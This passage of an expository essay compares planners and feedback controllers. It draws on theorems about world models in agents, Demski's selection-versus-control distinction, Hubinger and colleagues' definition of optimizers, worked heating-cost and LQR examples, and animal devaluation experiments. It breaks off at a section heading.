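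Looking at the printer gains nothing as measured by entropy, because the page was certain to be blank at the start and there was no uncertainty to remove. Touchette and Lloyd's measure concerns how predictable the result is, while optimization power depends on how rare the result would be under a baseline. *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* adds that such large gains are possible only if the world is already set up for them, like a lock that opens to the right key. In this example, the setup is the printer, which somebody had already built.

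Both measures cover simple cases. Touchette and Lloyd's longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, leaves memory, learning and adaptation to future work.

### Agents with many goals

Wentworth's repaired theorem works because the regulator doesn't know which task it will face. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for agents that can pursue many goals. It contrasts this result with the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behavior doesn't require an internal one.

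Their theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, which the agent can observe completely. There are at least two actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another don't change over time, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The goals are sequences of subgoals, such as reaching the bridge and then the town, or a choice between such sequences. On every goal with at most n subgoals, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can then work out each transition probability P with an error of at most

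√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The method relies on either-or goals. Suppose pushing a door opens it with some unknown probability. The agent can meet its goal either by pressing a red button and then having the door open at most k times in 100 pushes, or by pressing a green button and then having it open more than k times. A competent agent presses the button for the more likely result. If it presses green when k is 69 and red when k is 70, we can infer from its choices alone that the door opens on about 70 percent of pushes.

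If P is 0.5 and the agent always does as well as possible, goals with 51 subgoals are enough to find P to within 0.1. If the agent succeeds only half as often as it could, this takes 101 subgoals. The probabilities of rare events are harder to find. If P is 0.01, the error with 51 subgoals can still be 0.02, twice P itself, so the agent may know almost nothing about such events.

Richens and colleagues also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All of them failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. Even so, as the agents learned to handle longer goals, the average error of the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the goal length.

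None of this holds for agents that look only one step ahead. If pushing is the only action that can open a door, it is the best choice whether it works 10 or 90 percent of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that an optimal one-step agent's behavior puts no useful limits on any transition probability, so such an agent doesn't have to learn a world model. A thermostat can be set to many goals, but each is a single temperature rather than a sequence, so the theorem doesn't apply to thermostats either.

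The theorem is stronger evidence of a model than Conant and Ashby's, because the recovered probabilities can be used to predict what the environment will do. But Richens and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that the agent itself makes predictions. An agent that looked up the right action for every goal and history in an enormous table would satisfy the theorem without planning. Their proof requires the agent to see the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) argues that the conclusion holds without this condition.

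### A robot that relied on its carpet

A system with a narrow task in familiar surroundings can manage with much less knowledge. Horswill's *Analysis of Adaptation and Environment* describes Polly, a robot that gave simple tours of MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory. To avoid obstacles, Polly had to find which side had more free floor. A common solution was to match features in images from two cameras, calculate how far away those features were, and build a map of the scene.

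Polly needed only one image. It scanned each column of pixels from the bottom up until it reached a pixel with noticeable texture. The laboratory's carpet looked plain, so that pixel usually marked the foot of an obstacle. Polly then turned toward the side where the plain area reached highest. A cheap personal computer could do this in real time.

Horswill explains why this works by simplifying the map-building method one step at a time and recording what each step requires. To compare two sides, the robot needs only a measure that increases with distance, not the distance in meters. Height in the image works if the floor is flat and every obstacle rests on it. The robot can look for texture instead of obstacles if the floor has no texture and the obstacles do.

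He calls the set of environments in which a system works its *habitat*. Polly works wherever the map-building robot works and all these conditions hold. Elsewhere, Polly may fail. A tabletop that juts out over the floor appears higher in the image than the floor beneath its edge, so Polly would treat it as farther away than it is. Polly could also mistake a smooth wall for open carpet.

The map-building method also has hidden assumptions. A plain floor has no features to match, so the program must assume that the floor is flat wherever it finds none, and it could miss a sudden drop. Horswill notes that the flatness of the floor would not appear in either program, except perhaps in a comment.

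In a building with patterned carpets, Polly would detect obstacles everywhere. A designer could use Horswill's analysis to identify which part of the method to replace. Any other test that reliably distinguished carpet from obstacles, perhaps by color, would work, and the rest of the method could stay the same. Polly couldn't make that change itself, because the assumption that carpets are plain appears nowhere in its program.

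## Planners and controllers compared

Polly steered around a desk by reacting to the image in front of it, and its program never compared two ways of getting past. A route finder can compare a thousand routes before the drive starts. Demski tries to describe this difference in general with the terms *selection* and *control*.

### Simulated annealing and a heat-seeking missile

Demski's main example of selection is simulated annealing, the method that finds river networks with low energy loss. The computer constructs a complete network, calculates its loss and tries another. A bad network wastes some computing time but doesn't change how good any other network is. Only the network the computer finally returns matters.

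His main example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which has sensors that detect heat and actuators that change its direction. It flies a single path, so it can't try ten and keep the best one. Each turn affects both how close it gets and which turns are still possible.

*Selection vs Control* uses these examples to show that optimization power is much easier to measure for selection. For the annealing program, we can draw networks at random and count how many lose as little energy as the final one. The missile takes only one path, so somebody has to choose which hypothetical paths to use as a baseline. The missile may also contain no ranking of outcomes, so we might have to guess what it is steering toward.

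### Where the distinction blurs

Demski tries several ways to make the distinction exact, and he finds cases that don't fit.

One idea is that selection gets perfect feedback on every option, while control gets feedback on a path only when it is too late to change it. If rating an option takes almost no resources, a program can rate them all and return the best. As rating takes more resources, the program can try fewer options, until it has to commit to one without trying any, which is control.

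But many search methods have imperfect feedback. Programmers usually train neural networks with *stochastic gradient descent*, which estimates the slope from a small random sample of the data at each step, so the feedback is noisy. A chess program can't calculate the true value of most moves, so it uses estimates. Demski still counts both as selection. Conversely, a thermostat with a perfect thermometer would have perfect feedback about the temperature but would still be a controller.

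Another idea is that in control, earlier choices change what later choices are worth. This fits the missile but not the *multi-armed bandit*, a standard problem in which a gambler chooses among several slot machines, each with its own unknown odds. Playing one machine doesn't change the odds of the others, so they are worth as much as before. Demski still calls this a control problem, because the gambler wins or loses money on every play. Each time he tests an unfamiliar machine, he gives up a chance to play the one that has paid best so far.

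The bandit suggests a distinction between *offline* optimization, where only the end result matters, and *online* optimization, where every result counts. A company can let a neural network go through millions of bad versions in its laboratory, but wouldn't want to train the network from scratch on a website that customers are using. Demski thinks this is the best of his definitions, but natural selection is a counterexample. He is sure it is selection, yet it looks more like an online process because it has no final product and tests every variant in a living organism.

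Whether a process is online can also depend on whose losses we count. A plant breeder who wants one good variety can throw away a thousand seedlings and care only about the last generation. The process is offline from the breeder's point of view, although it works much like natural selection.

Demski also considers whether "selection" describes what goes on inside a system and "control" describes how well the system performs when viewed from outside. In a match, a chess program gets one chance to play each move, so we judge it as a controller. While choosing a move, it rates many possibilities, so we can also analyze it as a selection process. He suggests the two words may describe two kinds of analysis rather than two kinds of object, and admits he is still somewhat confused.

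Planners and controllers can also be nested more than once. A search program has to choose which option to rate next, and it can't recover the computing time used on a poor choice, so choosing well is itself a control problem. Some programs handle it by building a model of which options are likely to be good. If each trial takes enough computing time, it can be worth searching that model for the most informative trial.

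### Does only internal search count?

Demski wrote his essay in response to Hubinger and colleagues, who use the word "optimizer" much more narrowly. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective function explicitly represented inside the system. A planning program qualifies, and so does the algorithm that trains a neural network, because it searches through possible settings of the network. Bottle caps and ordinary thermostats don't qualify, however reliable they are.

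Hubinger said on AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research, that he and his coauthors had defined optimization "in a very mechanistic way". He mentioned Flint's essay and the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance as other approaches.

One reason to look inside a system is that we can always find some objective that fits its behavior. A brick perfectly maximizes the function that equals 1 if it does what it in fact does and 0 otherwise, but this doesn't help us predict anything. An objective that a system uses to choose its actions is more informative, because the system will still use it in unfamiliar situations, so we have some idea of what it will do there.

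Demski objects that the definition leaves out much more than bottle caps. He imagines a series running from bottle caps through thermostats, plants and guided missiles to chess programs. A missile that tracks its target with a model but steers by a formula isn't an optimizer by this definition, although it represents both the target and how to reach it. Plants also fail the test, even though they achieve complicated results in complicated surroundings. Demski thinks systems become "agent-like" somewhere before the chess program. He also warns that a system with no internal search could steer powerfully toward something harmful without following an explicit plan.

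Hubinger and colleagues care about search because they expect it to produce coherent objectives, but they acknowledge in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that. Their definition is useful for asking what a system will do in new situations, but not for judging how strongly it affects its surroundings, since a missile can destroy a building without comparing flight paths.

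### Searching the map or the territory

In *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (2021), Wentworth proposes a different division, based on where the options are. A route finder searches in a map, because the roads it compares are entries in a model. He counts thermostats, heat-seeking missiles and water flowing downhill as search in the territory, because they work directly on the world.

The same algorithm can work as a planner or a controller. Suppose someone has a pile of rocks and wants the heaviest one that doesn't outweigh a reference weight. He can compare each rock with the reference weight on a balance and, if it isn't too heavy, compare it with the best rock so far and keep the heavier one. Or he can weigh every rock, enter the weights in a spreadsheet and run the same comparisons there, but then he has to find the right rock in the pile, which may be difficult if he hasn't labeled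 them.

The balance requires fewer assumptions than the spreadsheet. Someone using the spreadsheet also has to assume that the scale stayed accurate, that they typed the numbers correctly and that they matched the result to the right rock. Wentworth sees the same advantage in feedback controllers, many of which work well even if the engineer's model of the system is somewhat wrong.

He can make the spreadsheet before he knows what he will need. If someone later asks for the lightest rock, or for three rocks that weigh ten kilograms together, he can find the answer in the data. Wentworth calls the map a capital investment. One commenter pointed out that a sorted list makes later searches much faster. With 1,000 rocks, going through the pile takes between 1,000 and 2,000 comparisons for every new reference weight. Sorting the rocks takes about 9,000 comparisons, but each new reference weight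 then takes only about 10. After five to ten reference weights, sorting takes fewer comparisons in total.

The list of weights is no help, though, if the next person wants the most beautiful rock, as another commenter noted.

The main objection to Wentworth's distinction is that a map is part of the territory. The spreadsheet is a pattern of charges in a computer, so both methods process physical information and may differ only in where that information is stored. This is true, but the location matters in practice because someone can easily delete a row from the spreadsheet and restore it a second later, whereas throwing a rock into the sea is harder to undo.

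Demski's and Wentworth's distinctions classify natural selection differently. Demski counts it as selection, along with route finders. In Wentworth's terms, it searches the territory, because it tests real organisms and the list of all possible DNA sequences exists only in a biologist's model.

A commenter who had reviewed Demski's essay preferred to distinguish search inside a system from search outside it. Hubinger and colleagues define the inner kind, while Flint's definition concerns only outward behavior. Either can occur without the other. A thermostat steers the temperature without an inner search, and the planner whose map still showed the destroyed bridge searched but didn't get the traveler to his goal.

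### Goals near and far

In *On Goal-Models* (2026), the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggests that control makes most sense close to the goal. The head of a company can mostly keep it on a steady upward course and correct deviations as they appear. A high school student who wants to run a major company is too far from that goal to steer toward it this way, and first has to choose among plans by how likely each is to succeed. Similarly, a rocket needs a target before it can aim, and a dancer controls her movements while practicing but first had to choose a piece, a style and a career.

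In this picture, selection sets the goals and control carries them out. But Ngo suggests that the standards by which people select come from another control process, in which people keep adjusting their lives to fit an image of themselves, such as "I'm a good person". The outermost process might therefore be control. When a commenter asked where these identities come from, the reply was that people prefer ones that fit their earlier identities, and that these ultimately go back to whatever the brain once rewarded.

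Another commenter objected that the student's choice is still control in Demski's sense, because the student gets only one career. A dancer who learned six dances and let her coach pick the best would be closer to selection. The objection is correct in Demski's terms, but Ngo's examples fit Wentworth's terms better, because the student compares imagined careers before pursuing one.

Simple correction works when every step that helps now also helps in the end, which doesn't depend on distance alone. The traveler at the riverbank was only a kilometer from his goal and still needed to plan, because the way there began with a walk in the opposite direction. A ship can cross an ocean by correcting its heading against a compass, as long as no land is in the way. Close goals are more likely to meet the condition for simple correction, which may be why Ngo's proposal seems plausible.

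### Two ways to heat a house

Feedback controllers are most useful when a quantity is easy to measure, something keeps disturbing it, and corrections take effect quickly. Planners are more useful when reaching a goal involves temporary losses, when costs vary over time, or when the task keeps changing. Heating a house can involve both kinds of problem.

Suppose electricity costs $0.10 per kilowatt-hour in the afternoon and $0.40 in the evening. A thermostat turns on the heating only after the house cools, which uses 6 kWh in the evening. A planner has a weather forecast and a model of how the house loses heat, so it warms the house in the afternoon.

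| | Bought at $0.10 | Bought at $0.40 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 0 kWh | 6 kWh | $2.40 |
| Planner | 7 kWh | 1 kWh | $1.10 |

The planner uses 2 kWh more than the thermostat because a warmer house loses more heat, but its total bill is less than half the thermostat's. If the price were a constant $0.25 per kWh, the planner's 8 kWh would cost $2.00 and the thermostat's 6 kWh would cost $1.50. With these quantities, preheating saves money only if the afternoon price is below about 71 percent of the evening price.

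Suppose the model leaves out a drafty window, and the house needs 2 kWh more than predicted. If the planner only carries out its schedule, the house will be too cold by the end of the evening. The thermostat would have used more electricity and kept the house warm. If the planner also measured the temperature and supplied the missing heat at the evening price, the bill would rise to $1.90.

*Scalable Supervisory HVAC Control for Linear Objectives* (2026) compares a simple control method, which lowers the set point when nobody is home and ignores prices, with one that shifts electricity use away from expensive hours and one that has perfect information. At a constant price, the simple method costs $24.48 and perfect information saves nothing more. When prices vary by time of day, the simple method costs $20.44, the price-aware one $18.96 and perfect information $18.65. About 90 percent of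 residential and commercial customers in the United States pay a constant price, so most would gain little from a planner.

Hot water offers more room for planning because a tank stores heat for hours. Reyes Premer, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Model predictive control lowers barriers to adoption of heat-pump water heaters*, tested a controller in an occupied house. It learned the residents' pattern of hot water use from only 30 days of records and heated the tank before predicted periods of heavy use. Energy costs were 23 percent lower than with a more powerful heater under standard control when prices varied by time of day, and 28 percent lower when prices changed every hour. This is encouraging, but the result comes from a single house, and the systems compared differed in equipment as well as control.

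Building the model that a planner uses is often the hard part. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) calls predictive control of heating and cooling mature, but reports that developing the models and installing the systems remain difficult.

### Replanning after every measurement

The controller in that house used *model predictive control*, which combines planning with feedback. For example, a computer might plan a house's heating for the next 24 hours but carry out only the first hour of the schedule. It then measures the temperature again, gets a new forecast and plans the next 24 hours from scratch. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Lee, 2026) also uses the name *receding-horizon control*, because the end of the plan moves forward with every step.

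*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one way for the computer to find each plan. The computer starts with random sequences of actions and uses the model to predict their results. It keeps the best sequences, fits a bell curve to them, draws new sequences from that curve and repeats the process. The draws soon concentrate on sequences that work well in the model.

With the drafty window, the first temperature measured in the evening would be lower than the model had predicted. The next plan would start from that lower temperature and include more heating. But unless the computer also corrected its model, each new plan would underestimate the heat loss, and the house might stay slightly too cold, as it does with a proportional thermostat.

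Replanning doesn't make an inaccurate model safe, either. *From Shadow to Light* (2025) warns that a sequence of actions can work well in such a model and make the real system unstable. For example, a planner whose model left out the delay in the shower's pipe could overcorrect, as the person at the tap did.

Searching again at each step also takes time, which may be fine for a house whose temperature changes over hours but not for a robot that is losing its balance.

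### Turning a plan into a rule

Planning in advance and storing the result as a feedback rule can avoid this delay. In a simple case, the rule is a single multiplication.

Let x be an error, such as how far a dial is from its target, and let u be the correction. The next error is

x′ = x + u

Large errors are undesirable, and so are large corrections, so we want to minimize the total cost

Σ (x² + u²)

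over all future steps. This is a *linear-quadratic* problem, because the next state depends linearly on x and u, while the cost depends on their squares.

Suppose the lowest possible cost from an error of x is p·x², for some number p we don't know yet. By Bellman's principle of optimality,

p·x² = min over u of [x² + u² + p·(x + u)²]

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = −p/(1 + p)·x. If we put this back into the equation and divide by x², we get p = 1 + p/(1 + p), which simplifies to p² − p − 1 = 0. The positive solution is the golden ratio, p ≈ 1.618. The best correction is therefore

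u ≈ −0.618·x

Starting from an error of 8, this rule has a total cost of about 104. Correcting the whole error at once costs 128, and correcting a quarter of the remaining error at each step costs about 155.

If the process lasts only a limited number of steps, the best fraction depends on how many are left. *Using Generalized Fibonacci Sequences for Solving the One-Dimensional LQR Problem* (Byström, Lystad and Nyman, 2010) works through a six-step case. With one step left, the best correction is zero, because the quantity being minimized doesn't include the error that follows. With two to six steps left, the best fractions are 1/2, 3/5, 8/13, 21/34 and 55/89, which are ratios of neighboring Fibonacci numbers. They approach 0.618 so quickly that the best first correction in a six-step problem is almost the same as in an endless one. The course slides *Discrete-time Linear Quadratic Optimal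 Control* show that in larger linear-quadratic problems, the best rule also approaches a fixed one under fairly general conditions.

The rule also works better than a fixed list of corrections. Suppose we first calculate the best corrections for an error of 8, and then something unexpectedly adds 5 to the error just before the measurement at step 2.

| Error at step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
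| Fixed list of corrections | 8 | 3.1 | 6.2 | 5.4 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Rule u = −0.618x | 8 | 3.1 | 6.2 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The fixed list never removes the extra 5, because it contains no correction for it, while the rule responds to the new error.

A predictive controller that searched for the best long sequence at every step would choose almost exactly the same corrections as the rule, so nobody could tell them apart by watching them work on this problem. Yet by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, only the predictive controller is an optimizer. The rule uses the number 0.618, which an engineer had already worked out by optimizing.

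The predictive controller and the fixed rule behave differently once the goal changes. If the weight on corrections rises tenfold, the cost function becomes x² + 10u² and the best rule becomes u ≈ −0.27x. A predictive controller can find the new corrections once someone changes the cost function in its program. The fixed rule contains no cost function, so it continues to multiply by 0.618, and its total cost is about 52 percent higher than necessary. A limit on the size of corrections would also cause problems for the fixed rule, because it would produce corrections larger than the system can make when x is large enough.

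For more complicated problems, engineers can train a neural network to provide the rule. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes agents that practice inside a learned model of the world and then act without planning. Running these agents takes little computation, but their behavior depends heavily on how good the model was during training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also warns against practicing on long imagined sequences too early, when the model is still poor.

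*Amortized Feedback Planning* (2026) compares a stored rule with the kind of planner it was trained to imitate. In an ordinary docking task, the rule did about as well as a planner that replanned at every step. When noise appeared late in the task, the rule did clearly worse. Some of that gap may come from the two systems getting into different situations along the way, rather than from the rule imitating the planner imperfectly.

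### Planners above controllers

Systems often combine a slow planner with faster controllers below it. *Hierarchical Control*, another section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook, explains that a single reasoning program that handles everything is a bad design because thinking about complex goals would make it too slow to avoid obstacles. In a layered design, the lower layers react quickly, look only a short way ahead, and pass a simplified description of the world to the layers above.

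The textbook's example is a delivery robot that can steer left, right or straight, but can't stop. The top layer receives a plan, a list of places to visit, and looks up the coordinates of the next one. The middle layer steers toward those coordinates. If a whisker on the front of the robot touches something, the middle layer steers left until the whisker is free. The bottom layer turns the wheels and reports the robot's position. The robot has no map of the obstacles, and the top layer needs no information about them.

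This division of work can fail when an obstacle affects the plan itself. Turning left won't get the robot out of every dead end, so the middle layer times out after 200 steps. In the textbook's program, the top layer then moves to the next place on the list, even though the robot never reached the previous one. A better top layer might plan another route, but it would need the obstacle's location from the middle layer, not only a report that the robot hadn't arrived.

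The hot water controller is also layered. The planner changes the set point, and the heater's own controls switch the heat pump on and off to hold it. If the forecast is poor, the tank may be at the wrong temperature for the next shower, but the heater still holds the last set point it received.

### Does powerful steering need search?

Hubinger and colleagues argue that search becomes more valuable as situations become more varied. They use a simplified model in which training provides a total of P bits of optimization and the system faces N kinds of situation, each requiring completely different behavior. Training can either tune the behavior for each situation directly or produce a system that does x bits of searching whenever it acts. If f(x) is the number of bits it takes to produce such a system, each situation receives

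(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose P is 1,000, producing a search of x bits uses up 20x of P, and the system can do at most 30 bits of searching. With 10 kinds of situation, direct tuning alone gives 100 bits for each, and adding the full 30-bit search reduces this to 70. With 100 kinds, direct tuning alone gives 10 bits for each, and adding the full search raises this to 34. Search is better here when there are more than 20 kinds of situation, because tuning has to cover every kind in advance, while the search only has to deal with the one that comes up.

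They admit that the model makes many questionable assumptions. In particular, it assumes that direct tuning has to start over in each new situation, but real situations have a lot in common, so practice in one usually helps with others.

They also argue that a search can be a short description of complicated behavior. Listing every turn through a long maze takes a lot of space, while a program that can solve any maze may take only a few lines. A training process that favors short programs might therefore produce a general search even if it used only one maze. One that favors fast programs would instead tend to produce rules that need little calculation when they run.

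Yudkowsky and Soares think that planning is a large part of why some systems steer so well. In *The Road to Wanting*, they compare a driver who has memorized the turns between two places with one who has learned the street map and can plan routes he has never driven. They argue that even a little planning is useful, because if a more flexible brain had brought no benefit until animals reached human intelligence, mice would have kept brains as small and energy-efficient as a spider's. This supports the value of flexibility but isn't direct evidence for planning, because a larger brain could also allow more reflexes and better senses.

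The chess program AlphaZero provides more direct evidence. It learned by playing against itself, and its trained neural network can propose moves immediately. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that these moves are too inaccurate to play directly. AlphaZero instead looks many moves ahead and uses the network to evaluate the positions it reaches, which makes it a much stronger player than the network alone.

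Hubinger and colleagues mention that simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly. In principle, no finite task requires search, because someone could list in advance what the planner would do in every situation, but the list can become impractically long. For 1,000 towns, a table with the best first road for every trip has about a million entries. If any of 30 roads might be closed, the table needs an entry for each trip under each combination of closures, or about 10¹⁵ in all. A planner needs only the map and a list of the closed roads.

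However, a system can sometimes handle many situations without a search or a large table. The one-line rule u = −0.618x gives the best response to infinitely many errors. Plants cope with widely varying light, soil and weather without any apparent search. Demski's claim that a system can steer powerfully without search is therefore plausible wherever a compact rule covers the whole range of situations.

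The disagreement is mostly about how many difficult tasks have such a rule. AlphaZero needs to look ahead because its network hadn't learned a rule for chess as good as the network and search together. A larger or better-trained network might learn one. Hubinger and colleagues suspected that a network trained to play chess well on its own would have to learn something like a tree search internally, in which case removing the search from the program would only move it into the network.

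## How to tell whether a system plans or reacts

A planner and a stored rule can produce the same actions, so watching a system isn't always enough to tell which one it uses. Philosophers have long argued about a simpler case, whether a thermostat believes or wants anything.

### Does a thermostat have beliefs?

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy argued that we can ascribe three possible beliefs to an on-off thermostat (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal (that the room should be OK). He added that the thermostat has no opinion about the weather or about who won the battle of Waterloo.

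McCarthy considers such a description legitimate if it gives the same information about a machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps us predict or repair the machine. He admits that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a simple thermostat to understand it. But the same description fits thermostats that measure temperature in quite different ways, and it helps to diagnose faults. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* gives an example from his own house, when the upstairs was too hot. He asked whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that the rooms were cold, or the furnace thermostat wrongly believed that the water was cold. Neither thermostat was mistaken, and the actual fault was a stuck valve that prevented a controller from turning off the hot water.

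The philosopher John Searle ridiculed John McCarthy's claim that thermostats can have beliefs. He called it his favorite exaggerated claim about computers, in a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024). McCarthy had already said that he made the claim partly to provoke. He also preferred to ascribe only as many beliefs as were needed to explain a thing's behavior, and so ascribed none to a stone.

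Daniel Dennett's main test for treating a system as an agent was whether doing so is useful. Someone who takes his *intentional stance* predicts a system's behavior by asking what a rational agent with certain beliefs and desires would do, while someone who takes the *physical stance* works from the laws of physics and the system's physical makeup. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples: a stone, a thermostat and a game-playing computer.

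If we say that a thrown stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws work better. The thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the temperature close to the setting". For the game-playing computer, Orseau and his colleagues use AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go. It contains a network that can play at a high level without looking ahead. A mechanical description of this network would be mostly a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot.

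The intentional stance can work very well on a system that only reacts. If it works, we have evidence that the system steers toward something, but not that it plans.

### A table that answers like a planner

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to everything a person could type in a conversation of limited length. The machine would seem intelligent, but it would only look up replies its programmers had thought of. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behavior, not just on the behavior.

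The same argument applies to planning. A machine that only looks up a chess planner's moves in a list would play any game on the list exactly as the planner does.

A stored list of responses could produce any finite record of behavior, so no such record can prove that a system plans. But in a game where the opponent has 35 legal moves each turn, a list covering every sequence of 20 opponent moves needs 35²⁰, or about 8 × 10³⁰, entries. A real animal or machine can store only a tiny part of such a list. If it keeps choosing well in situations that neither its own past nor its ancestors' could have covered, we can rule out a plain list, but not a compact general rule.

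One can test whether a system plans by changing its environment or its goal and observing how it responds. A planner that learns of the change can adjust its actions immediately, while a system that follows a stored rule continues as before unless the rule already covers the change.

### The wasp and the cricket

The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre tried something like this with a digger wasp in the nineteenth century and described it in his *Souvenirs entomologiques*. The wasp paralyzes a cricket to feed her young, drags it to the mouth of her burrow, goes in alone to look around, then comes back out and pulls the cricket in. While the wasp was inside, Fabre moved the cricket a short distance away. She came out, dragged it back to the entrance and went in again to look around. He did this forty times with one wasp, and she never pulled the cricket straight in.

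Later writers, including Dennett, used the story to show how behavior that looks intelligent can be a fixed routine. Most of them left out Fabre's conclusion that colonies differ. In another colony, the wasps gave up the extra inspection after two or three repetitions and dragged the cricket directly inside. In a third, they behaved like the first wasp. In *The Sphex Story* (2013), the philosopher Fred Keijzer traces how the retellings lost this caveat.

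The stubborn wasp is weaker evidence than it seems, because a planner might also check the burrow again in case a parasite had entered while she was retrieving the cricket. The flexible wasps don't prove much either, since a response that weakens with repetition would also have disappeared after a few trials. To separate these explanations, an experimenter has to change something that matters only to a system that takes account of the consequences of its actions.

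### Rats that no longer want the food

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson found a way to do this in *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981). The experiment has three stages.

- In training, hungry rats press a lever to get one kind of food pellet. A second kind arrives whether or not they press.
- In *devaluation*, the lever is absent. The rats eat one kind of pellet and then receive an injection of lithium chloride, which makes them ill, so they learn to avoid that food. For some rats it is the food they pressed for, and for others it is the free food.
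- In the test, the lever is back, but pressing it produces nothing.

Rats that had learned to avoid the lever's food pressed less than rats that had learned to avoid the free food.

Suppose each lever press has a one in ten chance of producing a pellet worth 10 units to a rat. A rat that plans knows that pressing leads to this food and multiplies the chance by what the food is worth now, so pressing is worth 1 unit before the food makes it ill and 0 afterwards. A rat that acts from habit stores only a tendency to press, with a strength of 1, learned from past rewards. It was away from the lever when the food made it ill, so the tendency hasn't changed and the rat keeps pressing.

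The test has to take place without food, because otherwise the habitual rat would soon get a pellet it now dislikes and start pressing less too. The free food is needed to rule out other effects of the illness. If the illness had merely made the rats sluggish or afraid of the box, it wouldn't matter which food they had eaten before it.

Another possible explanation is that the sight of the lever reminds the rat of a disgusting food and puts it off. Dickinson and colleagues addressed this in *Bidirectional Instrumental Conditioning* (1996) by having rats push a single pole to one side for one food and to the other side for another. Devaluing one food reduced pushes in the direction that had produced it. Since the pole looks the same either way, the rats must have connected each movement with its result.

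This is planning only in a modest sense. The rat takes into account what one action leads to and what that result is now worth, which requires looking only one step ahead. The experiment doesn't show that rats compare long sequences of actions.

### When practice turns into habit

Adams also varied the amount of training in *Variations in the Sensitivity of Instrumental Responding to Reinforcer Devaluation* (1982). Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less once the food had made them ill, but the illness had no detectable effect on pressing in rats that had made 500. The usual interpretation is that practice had turned an action aimed at food into a habit, much as an engineer can replace a planner with a stored rule. An animal can therefore act like a planner one week and like a reactive device the next, and its behavior will look the same until someone devalues the food.

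Researchers have found it hard to reproduce the effect of long training in people. In *A Specific Role for Posterior Dorsolateral Striatum in Human Habit Learning* (2009), Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues had people press buttons for snacks and then eat one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. People with one day of training pressed less for that snack afterward, but people with three days of training didn't. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to get such a result, including two direct attempts to repeat the 2009 experiment.

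People may still form habits but override them when they have time to think. Robert Hardwick and colleagues tested this in *Time-Dependent Competition Between Goal-Directed and Habitual Response Preparation* (2019) by having people practice which key to press for each symbol and then changing some of the correct keys. After long practice, people often pressed the old key when they had to answer very quickly, but rarely did when they had more time. So a devaluation test shows which process controls an action under the test's conditions, but the other process may still be present.

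### Agents and devices on a grid

Experimenters can't always take away the value of a goal, so Orseau and colleagues try to judge a system from its ordinary behavior. They turn Dennett's two stances into competing hypotheses: the system is either a *device*, which maps its recent inputs directly to an action, or an *agent*, which acts, more or less reliably, to maximize some function.

They start by giving the two hypotheses equal probability. Let A be the probability that the agent hypothesis gives to the observed moves, averaged over possible goals, and let D be the probability that the device hypothesis gives to the same moves, averaged over possible rules. By Bayes' rule,

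P(agent | moves) = A/(A + D)

Small differences in probability compound quickly over repeated moves. If each observed move has probability 0.9 under the agent hypothesis and 0.5 under the device hypothesis, ten moves favor the agent hypothesis by a factor of 1.8¹⁰, or about 357 to 1.

The test world is a grid with walls and four colored balloons. A device chooses among four directions using only its last move and what is in the cell ahead. That makes 24 possible situations and 4²⁴, or about 3 × 10¹⁴, possible rules. An agent has one of the four balloons as its goal and usually takes a shortest path to it. The experimenters moved a triangle around the grid by hand and calculated whether the device hypothesis or the agent hypothesis explained its path better.

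| Path | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Circles for 25 steps | device | 300 million to 1 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | agent | 900 to 1 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, where 36 would do | agent | 100,000 to 1 |
| 100 random steps | device | 12 to 1 |

The slow trip to the blue balloon is stronger evidence that the system is an agent than the perfect trip to the magenta one. The blue balloon is hard to reach, so a simple device would be unlikely to get there, even by an inefficient path.

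The result can depend heavily on which agents we allow. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned toward another. For that path, the agent hypothesis beats the device hypothesis by a huge margin if agents may change goals, but loses by a huge margin if they must keep the same goal throughout.

The answer also depends on which devices we allow. Suppose any computer program counts as a device, and shorter programs are more probable. Some of those programs calculate the best path to a balloon, so they plan even though they count as devices. Orseau and his colleagues point out that describing an agent as a device then lengthens the description by at most a fixed amount, the size of the program that works out what the agent would do. With enough data, the difference between the agent and device hypotheses nearly disappears.

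Even a clear result for "agent" doesn't show that a system plans. The triangle had no internal workings, and AlphaGo's network looks like an agent when it plays without searching.

### How well does a goal predict behavior?

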